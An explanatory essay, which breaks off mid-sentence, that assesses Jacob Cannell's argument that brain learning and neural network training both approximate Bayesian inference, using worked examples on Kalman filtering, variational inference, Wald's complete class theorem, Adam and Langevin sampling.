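# Bayesian learning in brains and neural networks, and whether it justifies comparing their training

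## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data. A learner starts with probabilities for a range of hypotheses, observes something, and raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it best. An artificial neural network is a computer program with many adjustable numbers, and training the network means adjusting those numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Some researchers hold that training a network and learning in a brain are both rough versions of Bayesian inference. If they are right, the two processes do the same job, and it starts to seem reasonable to compare how much computation each one uses.

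Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, gave the best-known statement of this view in an October 2022 essay on what he calls cumulative optimization power. He writes that biological and artificial networks "both implement effective approximations of bayesian learning". He infers that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, measures the same thing in a brain as in a machine. On that basis, he ranks animals and AI systems together in one table and forecasts human-level AI by about 2032.

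### The argument in steps

Cannell does not number his premises. Laid out in order, they come to something like this:

1. Training an artificial neural network approximates Bayesian inference.
2. Lifetime learning, meaning what one animal's brain learns between conception and death, approximates it too.
3. Evolution contributes comparatively little to large brains, because genomes hold little information and change slowly.
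4. Compute is a fair basis for ranking systems that do the same kind of inference.

The conclusion is that performance roughly follows P = C × T, where C is compute per step and T is the number of training steps.

For the claim about Bayesian learning, Cannell cites a single paper, Khan and Rue's *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021), which derives many standard training methods from one Bayesian objective. The paper is about machine learning algorithms, so the half of the claim that concerns brains needs other support. For that half, the essay relies mostly on imaging studies which found that language models and the language areas of the human cortex represent words in similar ways. These studies are evidence that brains and models develop similar representations, but they don't show whether either does so through anything like Bayesian inference.

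The premise about evolution is needed because P counts only operations within a lifetime. If most of a brain's abilities came from its genes, P would leave out most of the training. Cannell grants that this is true of the smallest brains, where evolution contributes far more than individual learning. In large brains he thinks learning contributes more, because the genome can hold only about as much information as a tiny brain, and because evolution makes one round of corrections per generation while a brain makes many per second. He estimates that a thirty-year-old's brain has run through about 10^11 cycles, the same order of magnitude as the number of generations back to our remote single-celled ancestors.

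Premise 4 is mostly implicit. The essay conveys it only through the word "then" in the sentence after the one about Bayesian learning: "Net training compute then measures the total intra-lifetime optimization power". Cannell came closer to arguing for it in April 2023, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, where he reasons that an agent can only steer the world if it can predict the consequences of its actions, that such prediction takes approximate Bayesian inference over observations, and that this inference requires a lot of compute. Even if all of that is true, it shows only that high intelligence needs a lot of compute, which is a much weaker claim than that two systems with equal compute will be about equally capable. Cannell himself says that P is "only a constraint on capabilities", though he thinks it is usually the binding one.

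The ranking by P also seems to come out in the right order, which gives him a separate line of support. This evidence doesn't depend on whether brains or networks are Bayesian, so a reader can judge the correlation separately from the premises about inference.

### Bayes' rule, networks and brains

Bayes' rule is a short formula for revising a probability. For a hypothesis h and data D:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

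P(h) is the *prior*, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis were true. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair and two-headed coins, and a coin drawn from it lands heads three times in a row. The prior is 1/2 for each kind. The likelihood of three heads is 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one, so the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is 8/9.

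The denominator, P(D), is the probability of the data averaged over every hypothesis being considered, weighted by the prior. It is easy to compute with two kinds of coin. In a neural network, however, every possible setting of the adjustable numbers is a separate hypothesis about how inputs relate to outputs, and no computer can go through them all. This is why everybody in this debate talks about *approximating* Bayesian inference.

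Those adjustable numbers are the network's *weights*. Each one fixes how strongly one unit in the network influences another. Training also needs a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss the right answers in the examples (often with a penalty added for extreme weights). *Gradient descent* then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

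new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate sets the size of each step. *Stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, uses the same procedure, which makes no explicit reference to probability, but estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. Each step then takes little enough computation to be repeated a very large number of times.

In a brain, the nearest thing to a weight is the strength of a *synapse*, the junction through which one nerve cell influences another. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and most neuroscientists take these lasting changes, called *synaptic plasticity*, to be a large part of what learning physically is. Natural selection acts on populations whose genomes vary. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, so a population's genes come to fit its surroundings without any individual having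 learned anything. Cannell is not the only one who wants a single account of all these processes. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) proposes one law for both learning algorithms and natural selection.

The unit of compute for machines is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Brains don't perform FLOPs, so anyone comparing the two has to choose something else to count. Cannell counts one operation per synapse per cycle, at 100 cycles per second. By this count, a honey bee with 10^9 synapses that takes 10^6 seconds to mature performs 10^9 × 10^2 × 10^6 = 10^17 operations in that time.

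### One weight, worked in full

The simplest example of what "learning is Bayesian inference" could mean is a learner that has to estimate a single weight, w. Its prior is a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The mean is the learner's best guess of w, and the variance measures how unsure it is. Each observation is y = w + noise, where the noise also has variance 1.

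By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of each observation. For bell curves, multiplying means adding up exponents:

posterior ∝ exp( −½w² − ½(y₁ − w)² − … − ½(yₙ − w)² )

The terms in w² add up to −½(1 + n)w², and the terms in w to w(y₁ + … + yₙ). Completing the square gives another bell curve, with

mean = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / (1 + n) and variance = 1 / (1 + n).

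So the prior has exactly the same effect as one extra observation of 0. In general, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the mean of the data, each weighted by its precision (Cook 2026, *Posterior mean*). For bell curves, precision is 1 divided by the variance. Here the prior has precision 1, and each observation adds another 1.

A learner doesn't have to store the old observations to do this. Write mₙ for the mean after n of them. A line of algebra turns the formula above into

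mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + (yₙ − mₙ₋₁) / (1 + n).

The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it saw. The new guess is the old guess plus a fraction 1/(1 + n) of that error. With four made-up observations it goes like this:

| Observation | Prediction error | Fraction applied | New mean | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prior) | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
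| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 1/4 |
| 2.25 | 1.0 | 1/5 | 1.45 | 1/5 |

The first and last observations are similar in size, but the first moves the guess by a full unit and the last by a fifth of a unit. Learning here is error correction, and the learner's uncertainty determines what fraction of the error it corrects. This fraction equals the new variance only because the noise has variance 1. In general, the fraction is the current variance divided by the sum of the current variance and the noise variance, so with a noise variance of 4, the first fraction would be 1/5 instead of 1/2. As Cook points out in *Kalman and Bayes average grades*, keeping a running average of school marks involves nearly the same calculation.

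Engineers call the fraction the *Kalman gain*, after the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. When the quantity evolves linearly and all the noise is Gaussian, the filter gives the exact Bayesian posterior. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) states that the gain goes up when the learner is unsure and down when the observations are noisy. Here the target is fixed, so the variance falls towards zero as 1/t, where t is the number of observations. The learner still has to keep track of the variance because, as *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (2017) notes, it determines how fast the estimate should move. If the target drifts, the steps stop shrinking. For example, if w changes by a random amount with variance 1/2 between observations, the fraction settles at 1/2, because the drift then adds as much uncertainty as each observation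 removes.

Now compare gradient descent. Take the loss on one observation to be half the squared error, ½(y − w)². Its slope is −(y − w), and the update becomes

new w = old w + learning rate × (y − old w).

This is the Bayesian update with the learning rate in place of 1/(1 + n). If a gradient-descent learner's estimate started at 0 and its learning rate followed the schedule 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it would reproduce the posterior mean exactly. But engineers normally pick the rate by trial and error, and plain SGD doesn't track a variance that could be used to set it. *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (2018) extends the Bayesian approach to whole networks by running a Kalman filter on each weight, with the gradients as the observations.

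The same arithmetic appears in models of animal learning. The classic model of conditioning, proposed by Rescorla and Wagner in 1972, says that an animal learns an association in proportion to its prediction error. A Kalman filter generalises this model by letting uncertainty set the learning rate. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, uses the Kalman filter to explain *latent inhibition*, in which an animal already familiar with a stimulus is slower to learn something new about it. On the Bayesian account, familiarity has reduced the animal's uncertainty and therefore its learning rate, as with a learner starting at the bottom row of the table. This explains the behaviour neatly, but it is harder to establish whether anything in the animal's synapses tracks a variance.

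The example makes the claim look stronger in two ways. First, its posterior is a bell curve, which has its peak and mean in the same place, so a method that finds only the most probable weight also finds the posterior mean and misses only the variance. In a lopsided or many-peaked posterior, the peak and mean generally differ. Second, the example has only one weight, so a single variance describes the uncertainty. With a billion weights, recording how the uncertainty about each is related to the uncertainty about the others takes a table of about 10^18 numbers.

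It also shows why premise 4 needs its own argument. The learner in the table uses a few operations per observation. Another learner could reweight a million candidate values of w after every observation. It would reach practically the same posterior with several hundred thousand times as many operations, and a ranking by compute would place it far ahead. Cannell would presumably answer that his model covers only "sufficiently flexible and efficient" networks and learning algorithms. He says evolution selects against brains that waste energy and the market selects against AI systems that waste money, so the successful ones should all be reasonably efficient. That may be true, but the comparison would then depend on efficiency at least as much as on Bayesian learning.

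### Where the idea came from

The claim about SGD is older than the essay. In *Concept Safety*, a LessWrong post from April 2015, Kaj_Sotala asked whether an AI might organise the world into roughly the same concepts as people do. In the comments, Cannell defended the hypothesis that the cortex uses one general learning algorithm for everything from vision to physics. He argued that strong forms of Bayesian inference can learn anything there is to learn, and that the success of modern SGD, "a scalable approximation of bayesian inference", further supported the hypothesis. He added that the brain probably used something better than SGD.

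A commenter called Houshalter objected that SGD "has nothing to do with bayesianism". He called it a general optimization method, and said optimization can also be used to design an aeroplane wing or find the shortest route between cities. Bayesian inference, he argued, instead weighs every possibility by its probability and doesn't provide a way to search for the best one. He also doubted that the brain did better than SGD, because brains are noisy and get each experience only once, while a computer can go over the same data many times.

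Cannell replied that inference problems can be recast as optimization problems and vice versa. He said that computing the full joint distribution over all variables takes far too much computation, so models simplify it, first by breaking it into smaller factors and then by using simple shapes such as Gaussians. On his account, SGD is equivalent to approximate maximum-likelihood inference that tracks only the mean of each variable, and "the variance is related to the learning rate".

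The one-weight example supports his last point, at least for a learning rate that shrinks on the right schedule. But he conceded more than his tone suggests. Maximum likelihood picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, without using a prior. After the first observation in the table, a maximum-likelihood learner would guess 2.0, while the Bayesian guesses 1.0. The gap closes as data accumulate, so its size depends largely on how much data a learner has for each thing it must learn.

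The same year, Cannell expanded the position into an essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which already contains most of the later premises. In it he lists SGD among "various approximate Bayesian methods" and treats the brain's initial wiring as a prior over possible minds. He also argues that the genome can specify only a limited amount of information, so nearly everything in an adult mind must be learned. He concluded that human-level AI might arrive around the time engineers could train networks with computing power similar to the brain's, which he measured "very roughly in terms of neuron/synapse counts". By 2022 he was multiplying that count by the length of a training run or a childhood.

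## What counts as approximating Bayesian inference

"Approximating Bayesian inference" can mean at least four things: behaving as a Bayesian would, using an update rule that follows from Bayes' rule under certain assumptions, having states that are random draws from a posterior, or tracking one's own uncertainty and using it. A system can do one of these without doing another, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the rest.

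### Four claims under one name

The claim about behaviour is that the system makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with a stated prior and likelihood when both are given the same data. A persistent mismatch on new data would refute it. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, built a system that passes this test almost perfectly. They used the number game, in which people see a few numbers from 1 to 100 produced by a hidden program and judge which others it would produce. A well-known Bayesian model of the game weighs 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" or "numbers between 50 and 60".

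Lake and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 artificial rounds generated from that Bayesian model. On new sets of numbers, the transformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the transformer computes its predictions in a single pass through its layers, without summing over the 5,084 hypotheses. The pass involves no randomness, so it isn't drawing samples from a posterior either.

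The claim about derivation is that the update rule follows from Bayes' rule under certain assumptions. Khan and Rue make this kind of claim about many standard training methods. A mistake in the mathematics would refute it. If the claim is about a particular system, a measurement showing that the system's updates have some other form would also refute it.

A learning rule with a valid Bayesian derivation can still give the wrong answer if the assumptions behind it are false. The shrinking learning rates that gave the Bayesian mean for one weight were right only for noise of variance 1. If the noise has variance 4, a gradient-descent learner using those rates still arrives at 1.45 after the four observations worked through earlier, while a Bayesian who knew the true variance would arrive at 7.25/8, or about 0.91.

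A system might instead sample, holding one hypothesis at a time and switching between them at random, so that it spends time on each in proportion to its posterior probability. To test this, an experimenter would record many states and compare their frequencies with the posterior. With the bag of fair and two-headed coins, three heads in a row make the posterior probability of "two-headed" 8/9, so a sampler should give that answer eight times in nine. It would be right only 80% of the time, because (8/9)² + (1/9)² = 65/81. A Bayesian who wants to be right as often as possible would always answer "two-headed" and be right 89% of the time. A perfect sampler can therefore fail the test of behaviour. People in learning experiments often answer like the sampler, which psychologists call probability matching.

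That leaves the claim that a system represents uncertainty and uses it. The natural test is to change how reliable an observation is while keeping its value the same. If nothing inside the system changes, it doesn't represent uncertainty. If something changes but later learning and choices stay the same, the system doesn't use the uncertainty. A system can pass both parts of the test and still approximate Bayesian inference poorly. For example, a learner that counts every observation as two independent ones tracks a variance and adjusts its steps accordingly, but after the same four observations it has a mean of about 1.61 and a variance of 1/9, when the correct values are 1.45 and 1/5.

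This last claim is far from trivial for brains. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, ask whether neurons encode only single values or also how certain those values are, and whether later computations use that certainty. They note that almost all theories of neural computation in the previous thirty years assumed single values.

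### Measuring the distance from the posterior

An approximation can be good or bad, so the word needs a measure. The usual one is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, from one probability distribution q to another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all h of q(h) × log( q(h) / p(h) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p usually changes its value, so it isn't an ordinary distance.

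A learner that wants the q closest to the posterior seems to be stuck, since it would need the posterior to measure the divergence. *Variational inference* gets round this by scoring each q with quantities the learner can calculate:

score(q) = average of log P(D | h) under q − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is higher when q puts more probability on hypotheses that fit the data, and the second lowers the score as q moves away from the prior. By Bayes' rule, the score also equals log P(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior). Since log P(D) is the same for every q, the q with the highest score is the one closest to the posterior, and the learner can find it without calculating P(D).

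For the bag of coins after three heads, using natural logarithms, the scores look like this:

| Probability q gives to "two-headed" | Expected fit | Distance from prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (the prior) | −1.040 | 0 | −1.040 |
| 8/9 (the posterior) | −0.231 | 0.344 | −0.575 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

Complete certainty fits the three heads best, but it moves too far from the prior to win.

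A learner with two hypotheses can consider every possible q, but one with a billion weights has to restrict itself to a simple family. A common choice is a *factorized* approximation, which treats the weights as independent of each other and so requires one variance per weight instead of the table of 10^18 numbers.

Two weights are enough to show what this costs. Suppose each has the prior N(0, 1), and the learner only ever observes their sum, w₁ + w₂, plus noise of variance 1. It makes four observations, which average 2.25. The squared terms in the exponent of the posterior add up to

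−½(5w₁² + 8w₁w₂ + 5w₂²).

Each weight then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 5/9, and the correlation between them is −0.8. The correlation is negative because if one weight is larger, the other has to be smaller to produce the same sum.

A factorized approximation can't represent the cross term 8w₁w₂. The one that minimizes KL(q ‖ posterior) gives each weight the variance it would have if the other weight were known. For w₁, only the 5w₁² term then determines the variance, which is 1/5.

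| | Exact posterior | Factorized approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each weight | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of each weight | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Variance of w₁ + w₂ | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Variance of w₁ − w₂ | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The means are exactly right, and the variances of the weights are nearly three times too small. The bottom row is worse. The learner has seen nothing at all that bears on the difference between the weights, so the exact posterior leaves its variance at 2, where it started. The factorized approximation cuts it to 0.4. (Minimising the divergence the other way round, KL(posterior ‖ q), would give each weight the right variance, but it requires averages over the posterior, which the learner doesn't have.)

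This learner looks perfectly Bayesian if an experimenter measures only its average predictions, but not if they also measure its confidence.

### The objection that the claim is empty

Bayes' rule determines how to update a prior, but not which prior to start with. Anyone who wants to call a system Bayesian can therefore look for a prior that makes the description fit, and a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald suggests that they will often find one.

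The coins show how this can happen. A player watches three tosses and guesses which kind of coin it is. Only whether a tail comes up matters, so there are four deterministic strategies. The sensible one is to guess "two-headed" after three heads and "fair" otherwise. This is optimal for any prior that gives two-headed coins a probability of at least 1/9. Always guessing "fair" is optimal for any prior of 1/9 or less, so a player who ignores the data still counts as Bayesian. Even always guessing "two-headed" is optimal for someone who is certain beforehand that the bag holds no fair coins. Only the reverse of the sensible strategy, guessing "fair" after three heads and "two-headed" otherwise, is optimal for no prior.

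Wald's theorem generalises this. One decision rule *dominates* another if its expected loss is no larger in any state of the world and smaller in at least one. A rule that no other rule dominates is *admissible*. The complete class theorem says that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is Bayesian for some prior or is a limit of such rules. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, set out the main versions:

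- If there are finitely many states of the world and all losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayesian for some prior.
- For continuous quantities, one of Wald's versions requires the possible parameter values to form a closed and bounded set, the probabilities and losses to vary continuously, the set of actions to be compact (roughly, also closed and bounded), and each prior to have a single best rule. Then, for any rule whatever, some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every state.
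- A later version, due to Brown, lets the parameters range without bound. Its main requirements are probability densities that are positive everywhere, and a loss that is strictly convex in the action and grows without limit as the action does. Every admissible rule is then a limit of Bayesian ones.

Some limits of Bayesian rules look quite un-Bayesian. After a first observation of 2.0, a Bayesian whose prior has variance K guesses 2K/(K + 1), which is 1.98 when K is 99. As K grows, the guess approaches 2.0, the maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses no prior. The converse of the theorem is false, because a limit of Bayesian rules can itself be dominated, as Charles Stein showed for estimating several means at once.

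Lucien Le Cam later removed the requirement that the set of decisions be compact, as *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) recounts. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) removes all such conditions by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. When such priors are allowed, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayesian for a prior that gives every state a nonzero probability.

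None of this proves that brains or trained networks are Bayesian. The theorem covers only undominated rules, and a learner with limited time and memory is probably dominated by some slower one. But someone who says only that the learner is *approximately* Bayesian, without saying how close, can't use this limit to answer the objection. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Davis (2013) makes a related point about two other theorems, by Cox and de Finetti, which show that some probabilistic model of a rational reasoner exists but not that a useful one does.

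Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that psychology researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities until a Bayesian model fits whatever people do. Critics make a similar objection to the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living systems maintain themselves by minimising what is essentially the variational score with its sign reversed. According to Kearney's *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), Friston has answered that the principle is a mathematical construct, so falsifiability isn't clearly a goal for it.

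Griffiths and colleagues accept that nobody can falsify the Bayesian framework as a whole. They say the same of connectionism and the germ theory of disease, and argue that frameworks should be judged by whether they produce useful models. But a specific model can fail if its prior and likelihood are fixed in advance. One of their examples is a 2006 study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum of everyday predictions, such as how much money a film will make. The researchers estimated the priors from real data and derived the model's predictions from them, so they could not adjust the priors afterwards. In the coin game, fixing the prior at 1/2 rules out every way of playing except the sensible one.

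Even with a free prior, a Bayesian model can rule out a fair amount of possible behavior if its hypotheses and likelihood stay fixed. Lake and colleagues also tried to predict how people play the number game. With its original prior, the Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with people's answers. Given 66 and 78, for instance, the model assigned a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6", which people mostly missed. Fitting all 5,084 prior probabilities to human data raised the correlation only to 0.67. Fitting the likelihood as well, which took more than half a million adjustable numbers, raised it to 0.78. These correlations are for sets of numbers outside the data used for fitting, so they don't show how closely a free prior could match people in principle. They do suggest that most of the model's flexibility to fit people's answers in this case came from the likelihood.

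So the reply works for a model that specifies its hypotheses, likelihood and prior. Cannell's premise about brains and networks specifies none of these, which makes it closer to a framework than a prediction.

### When no hypothesis is true

If everything is fixed in advance, all the hypotheses may be false. Statisticians call this *misspecification*, and it is the normal case for real learners. No setting of a network's weights is likely to describe exactly how the world produces text or images.

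The result then depends on the KL divergence again, this time measured from the truth to each hypothesis. If the observations are independent and the prior gives every hypothesis some probability, the posterior normally concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, which is the one that predicts the data best on average. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the learner considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%, which it thinks equally likely. The divergences are 0.020 and 0.105. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the learner's odds are about 4,700 to 1 that the coin is fair, and more tosses will make it more confident in this false conclusion.

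A learner that never updates, and keeps giving each possibility a probability of 1/2, predicts heads with probability 65%. Its divergence from the truth is about 0.005, a quarter of the Bayesian's, so exact Bayesian learning predicts worse here than no learning at all. Cannell remarked in 2015 that strong forms of Bayesian inference can learn anything there is to learn, but that requires the hypotheses to include the truth or something near it. The example also shows that good predictions are weak evidence of closeness to a posterior, because a system can have either without the other.

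### The problem and the algorithm

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The *computational* level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The *algorithmic* level describes the procedure and the representations it uses, and the *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr used bird flight as a comparison. Aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, and anatomy explains how feathers, muscles and bones produce it.

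Bayes' rule can describe the best answer to a problem, at the computational level, or the steps a system takes, at the algorithmic level. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) warn against concluding that people run something like Bayes' rule in their heads just because they behave as Bayesian inference predicts. A quite different mechanism might closely approximate Bayesian inference.

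The claim about behaviour is computational. The claims about sampling and represented uncertainty are algorithmic, and they become claims about implementation once someone names the neurons or weights involved. Derivability is harder to classify. It describes the form of an update, which is an algorithmic matter, but the same update may also have a non-Bayesian derivation. For example, gradient descent on a squared error can be justified without mentioning a prior. A Bayesian derivation alone therefore doesn't show that anything in the system represents a prior.

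Few researchers seem to hold the strongest algorithmic view. Bowers and Davis defined a Bayesian algorithm as one that stores priors as probability distributions, estimates likelihoods from incoming data, and multiplies the two for at least some alternative hypotheses. In their 2012 reply, Griffiths and colleagues doubted that anyone believes the mind works this way. They argued that exact inference would be hopeless even for smell, which involves about 1,000 kinds of receptor and up to 10,000 recognisable odours.

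In one proposed mechanism, a person stores examples of past events and, when faced with something new, recalls the ones that resemble it. The stored examples act like samples from a prior, and resemblance acts like a likelihood. The proof that this approximates Bayesian inference refers to a prior and a likelihood, but the procedure itself uses only memory and similarity.

Cannell writes that brains and networks "implement" approximations of Bayesian learning, which suggests a claim at the algorithmic level. If the only evidence is that both end up with good predictions, it supports a claim only at the computational level and doesn't establish what resources the procedure requires.

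## Deriving neural network training from Bayes' rule

For artificial networks, we have better evidence of Bayesian learning than good predictions, because engineers know exactly what the training algorithm does and can compare it mathematically with Bayes' rule. Khan and Rue, whom Cannell cites, connect the two by treating a network's weights as the centre of an approximate posterior, which training gradually improves. Other researchers treat the weights as a random draw from the posterior. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but it applies to ordinary training only with simplifications and assumptions that matter a lot.

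### From the variational score to Adam

Khan and Rue start from the variational score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. Up to a constant, it is

cost(q) = average loss under q − entropy of q

Here q is a probability distribution over the weights, and *entropy* measures how spread out it is. The loss is the total over the examples, plus a penalty for extreme weights that acts as the prior. If the loss on each example is minus the log of its likelihood (for example, half the squared error for Gaussian noise of variance 1), the q that minimizes the objective is the exact posterior. Without the entropy term, the best q would put all its probability on the weights with the lowest loss, which ordinary training tries to find.

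The next step is to restrict q to a manageable family, such as bell curves with mean m and precision S, and improve it in small steps. The ordinary slope of the function being minimized doesn't account for how much a change in m alters q. If q has variance 100, moving its mean from 0 to 1 hardly changes it, and the KL divergence between the old and new curves is 0.005. If q has variance 0.01, the same move leaves almost no overlap between the two curves, and the divergence is 50. The *natural gradient* therefore measures the size of a step by the KL divergence it causes. For the mean of a bell curve, this means multiplying the ordinary slope by the variance, so a more uncertain learner moves further. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* proposes a law that also includes rescaled slopes of this kind.

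For bell curves, the resulting *Bayesian learning rule* is

new S = (1 − ρ) × old S + ρ × average curvature

new m = old m − ρ × average slope / new S

where ρ is the learning rate, the curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes, and both averages run over q. The updates stop when the average slope is zero and S equals the average curvature. The learner then has the most certainty about weights where a small change would raise the loss steeply.

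In the one-weight example with its four observations, the slope of the total loss at w is 5w − 7.25, and the curvature is 5 everywhere. Starting from the prior, N(0, 1), a single update with ρ = 1 gives the exact posterior, with S = 5 and m = 7.25/5 = 1.45.

Gradient descent follows from two simplifications. The first is to fix S at 1. The entropy of q is then constant and drops out of the problem. The second is to replace the average slope with the slope at m, which leaves

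new m = old m − ρ × slope at old m

With ρ = 0.1, the mean in the example goes from 0 to 0.73, 1.09 and 1.27 in the first three steps, and is within 1% of 1.45 after seven. The variance should be 0.2, but it is still 1 because the derivation fixed it there, and more data would not change it. Plain gradient descent doesn't store this variance or any other measure of uncertainty. Khan and Rue accept this, describing non-Bayesian solutions as crude approximations of Bayesian ones and saying that a method like SGD gives no information about S.

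Using only the slope at m changes nothing in this example, because the slope is a linear function of w, so its average equals its value at the centre. It can change the result for other losses. Suppose the loss falls at a rate of 1 until w = 0 and then rises at a rate of 9. Gradient descent settles at 0, at the edge of the steep side. A learner that averages the slope over a bell curve of variance 1 settles at −1.28, where only a tenth of the curve lies on the steep side.

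Newton's method, a classical way to find a minimum, comes from keeping S free, using only the slope and curvature at m, and setting ρ to 1. It divides the slope by the current curvature, so it also reaches 1.45 in one step here. It discards the averaging over q and all memory of earlier curvatures, but it still gives an estimate of the uncertainty. In *Laplace's method*, statisticians centre a bell curve on the minimum and use the curvature there as its precision. With a billion weights, however, S is another table of 10^18 numbers.

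*Adam*, one of the most widely used optimizers for neural networks, takes more simplifying:

- It keeps one scale per weight, which discards all correlations between weights.
- It estimates the slope from a random batch of examples, and only at m.
- It replaces the curvature with a running average of the squared slope, and divides by the square root of that average.
- It uses *momentum*, which carries part of the previous step over into the next one.

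Some of these have their own Bayesian derivations. *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (2018) derives a form of momentum by replacing the ordinary distance in the classical method with the KL divergence. Khan and Rue credit Aitchison's work on Bayesian filtering with justifying the square root.

The squared slope is harder to defend as a measure of uncertainty. At w = 1.45 the slope of the total loss is zero, so a batch containing all four observations gives a squared slope of zero. A precision of zero would mean infinite variance. A better estimate squares the slope for each observation separately, adds up the squares, and then adds the prior's precision of 1. This gives 3.95, reasonably close to the true precision of 5. Adam combines the slopes in a batch before squaring, so positive and negative slopes cancel. Khan and Rue report that Adam's squared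 slopes give poor estimates of uncertainty, and that squaring each example's slope separately works better.

So the derivation is real, but it supports less than Cannell needs. Khan and Rue use the same procedure to derive the Kalman filter, ridge regression and dropout, the practice of randomly switching off units during training. Anyone who can choose the family of distributions and the approximations has a lot of freedom to arrive at an algorithm that already exists. Khan and Rue also say they aren't claiming that these algorithms work well *because* they follow from the rule. And the methods derived from the rule don't share a common number of operations per step, since they include both gradient descent and Newton's method.

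### Training as random sampling

The sampling approach starts from a different question: what would a learner have to do so that, in the long run, it visited each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability? One answer comes from *Langevin dynamics*, which physicists use to describe a particle rolling downhill while molecules knock it about. Let U(w) be the total loss, again including the penalty that stands for the prior. The learner follows its slope and adds a random kick at every step:

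new w = old w − (ε/2) × slope of U + √ε × (a random draw from N(0, 1))

To see where this leads, imagine a large crowd of such learners, with density p(w) at each value of w. When the steps are very small, the slope carries the crowd downhill at a rate of −½U′(w)p(w), where the prime means "slope of". The kicks spread it from crowded places to emptier ones at a rate of −½p′(w). The density stops changing when these flows cancel:

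−½U′(w)p(w) − ½p′(w) = 0

Dividing by p(w) shows that the slope of log p is −U′, so p is proportional to exp(−U). Since U is the negative log of the prior times the likelihood, p is the posterior.

The match is only approximate with steps of finite size. In the one-weight example, where the posterior variance is 0.2, the long-run variance is 0.229 for ε = 0.1 and 0.203 for ε = 0.01.

Each step requires the slope of the total loss, which takes a pass through all the data to compute. In 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed estimating the slope from random batches instead, in a method called *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, or SGLD. The batches introduce their own noise, but the update multiplies that noise by ε and the added noise by √ε, so the batch noise becomes negligible by comparison as ε shrinks.

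The settings of the algorithm determine which posterior it samples. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) gives this relationship for neural networks. If T is the strength of the added noise and γ the strength of *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero, the implied prior is a bell curve with variance T/γ. Doubling the weight decay therefore halves the prior variance.

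Theorists like SGLD because it converges to a known distribution, but ordinary training doesn't add the noise that SGLD does. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use SGLD to analyse two kinds of network, and call it a naive approximation of SGD that replaces batch fluctuations with uncorrelated noise. Whether batch noise alone can produce the same distribution is a separate question.

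### Plain SGD as a sampler

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, took up that question for SGD with a constant learning rate. Such a learner heads for a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it indefinitely, because every batch gives a slightly different slope. They asked when this bouncing has the same spread as the posterior. Their answer rests on four assumptions:

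- The batch noise in the slope is Gaussian.
- Its size and shape stay constant in the region where the learner bounces around.
- The steps are small enough to treat training as continuous in time.
- The loss in that region is close to a quadratic bowl.

For a single weight, the long-run variance is then

step size × noise variance / (2 × batch size × curvature)

where the noise variance is that of the slope on a single example, and the curvature is that of the average loss per example. The posterior variance is 1 / (number of examples × curvature). The two are equal when

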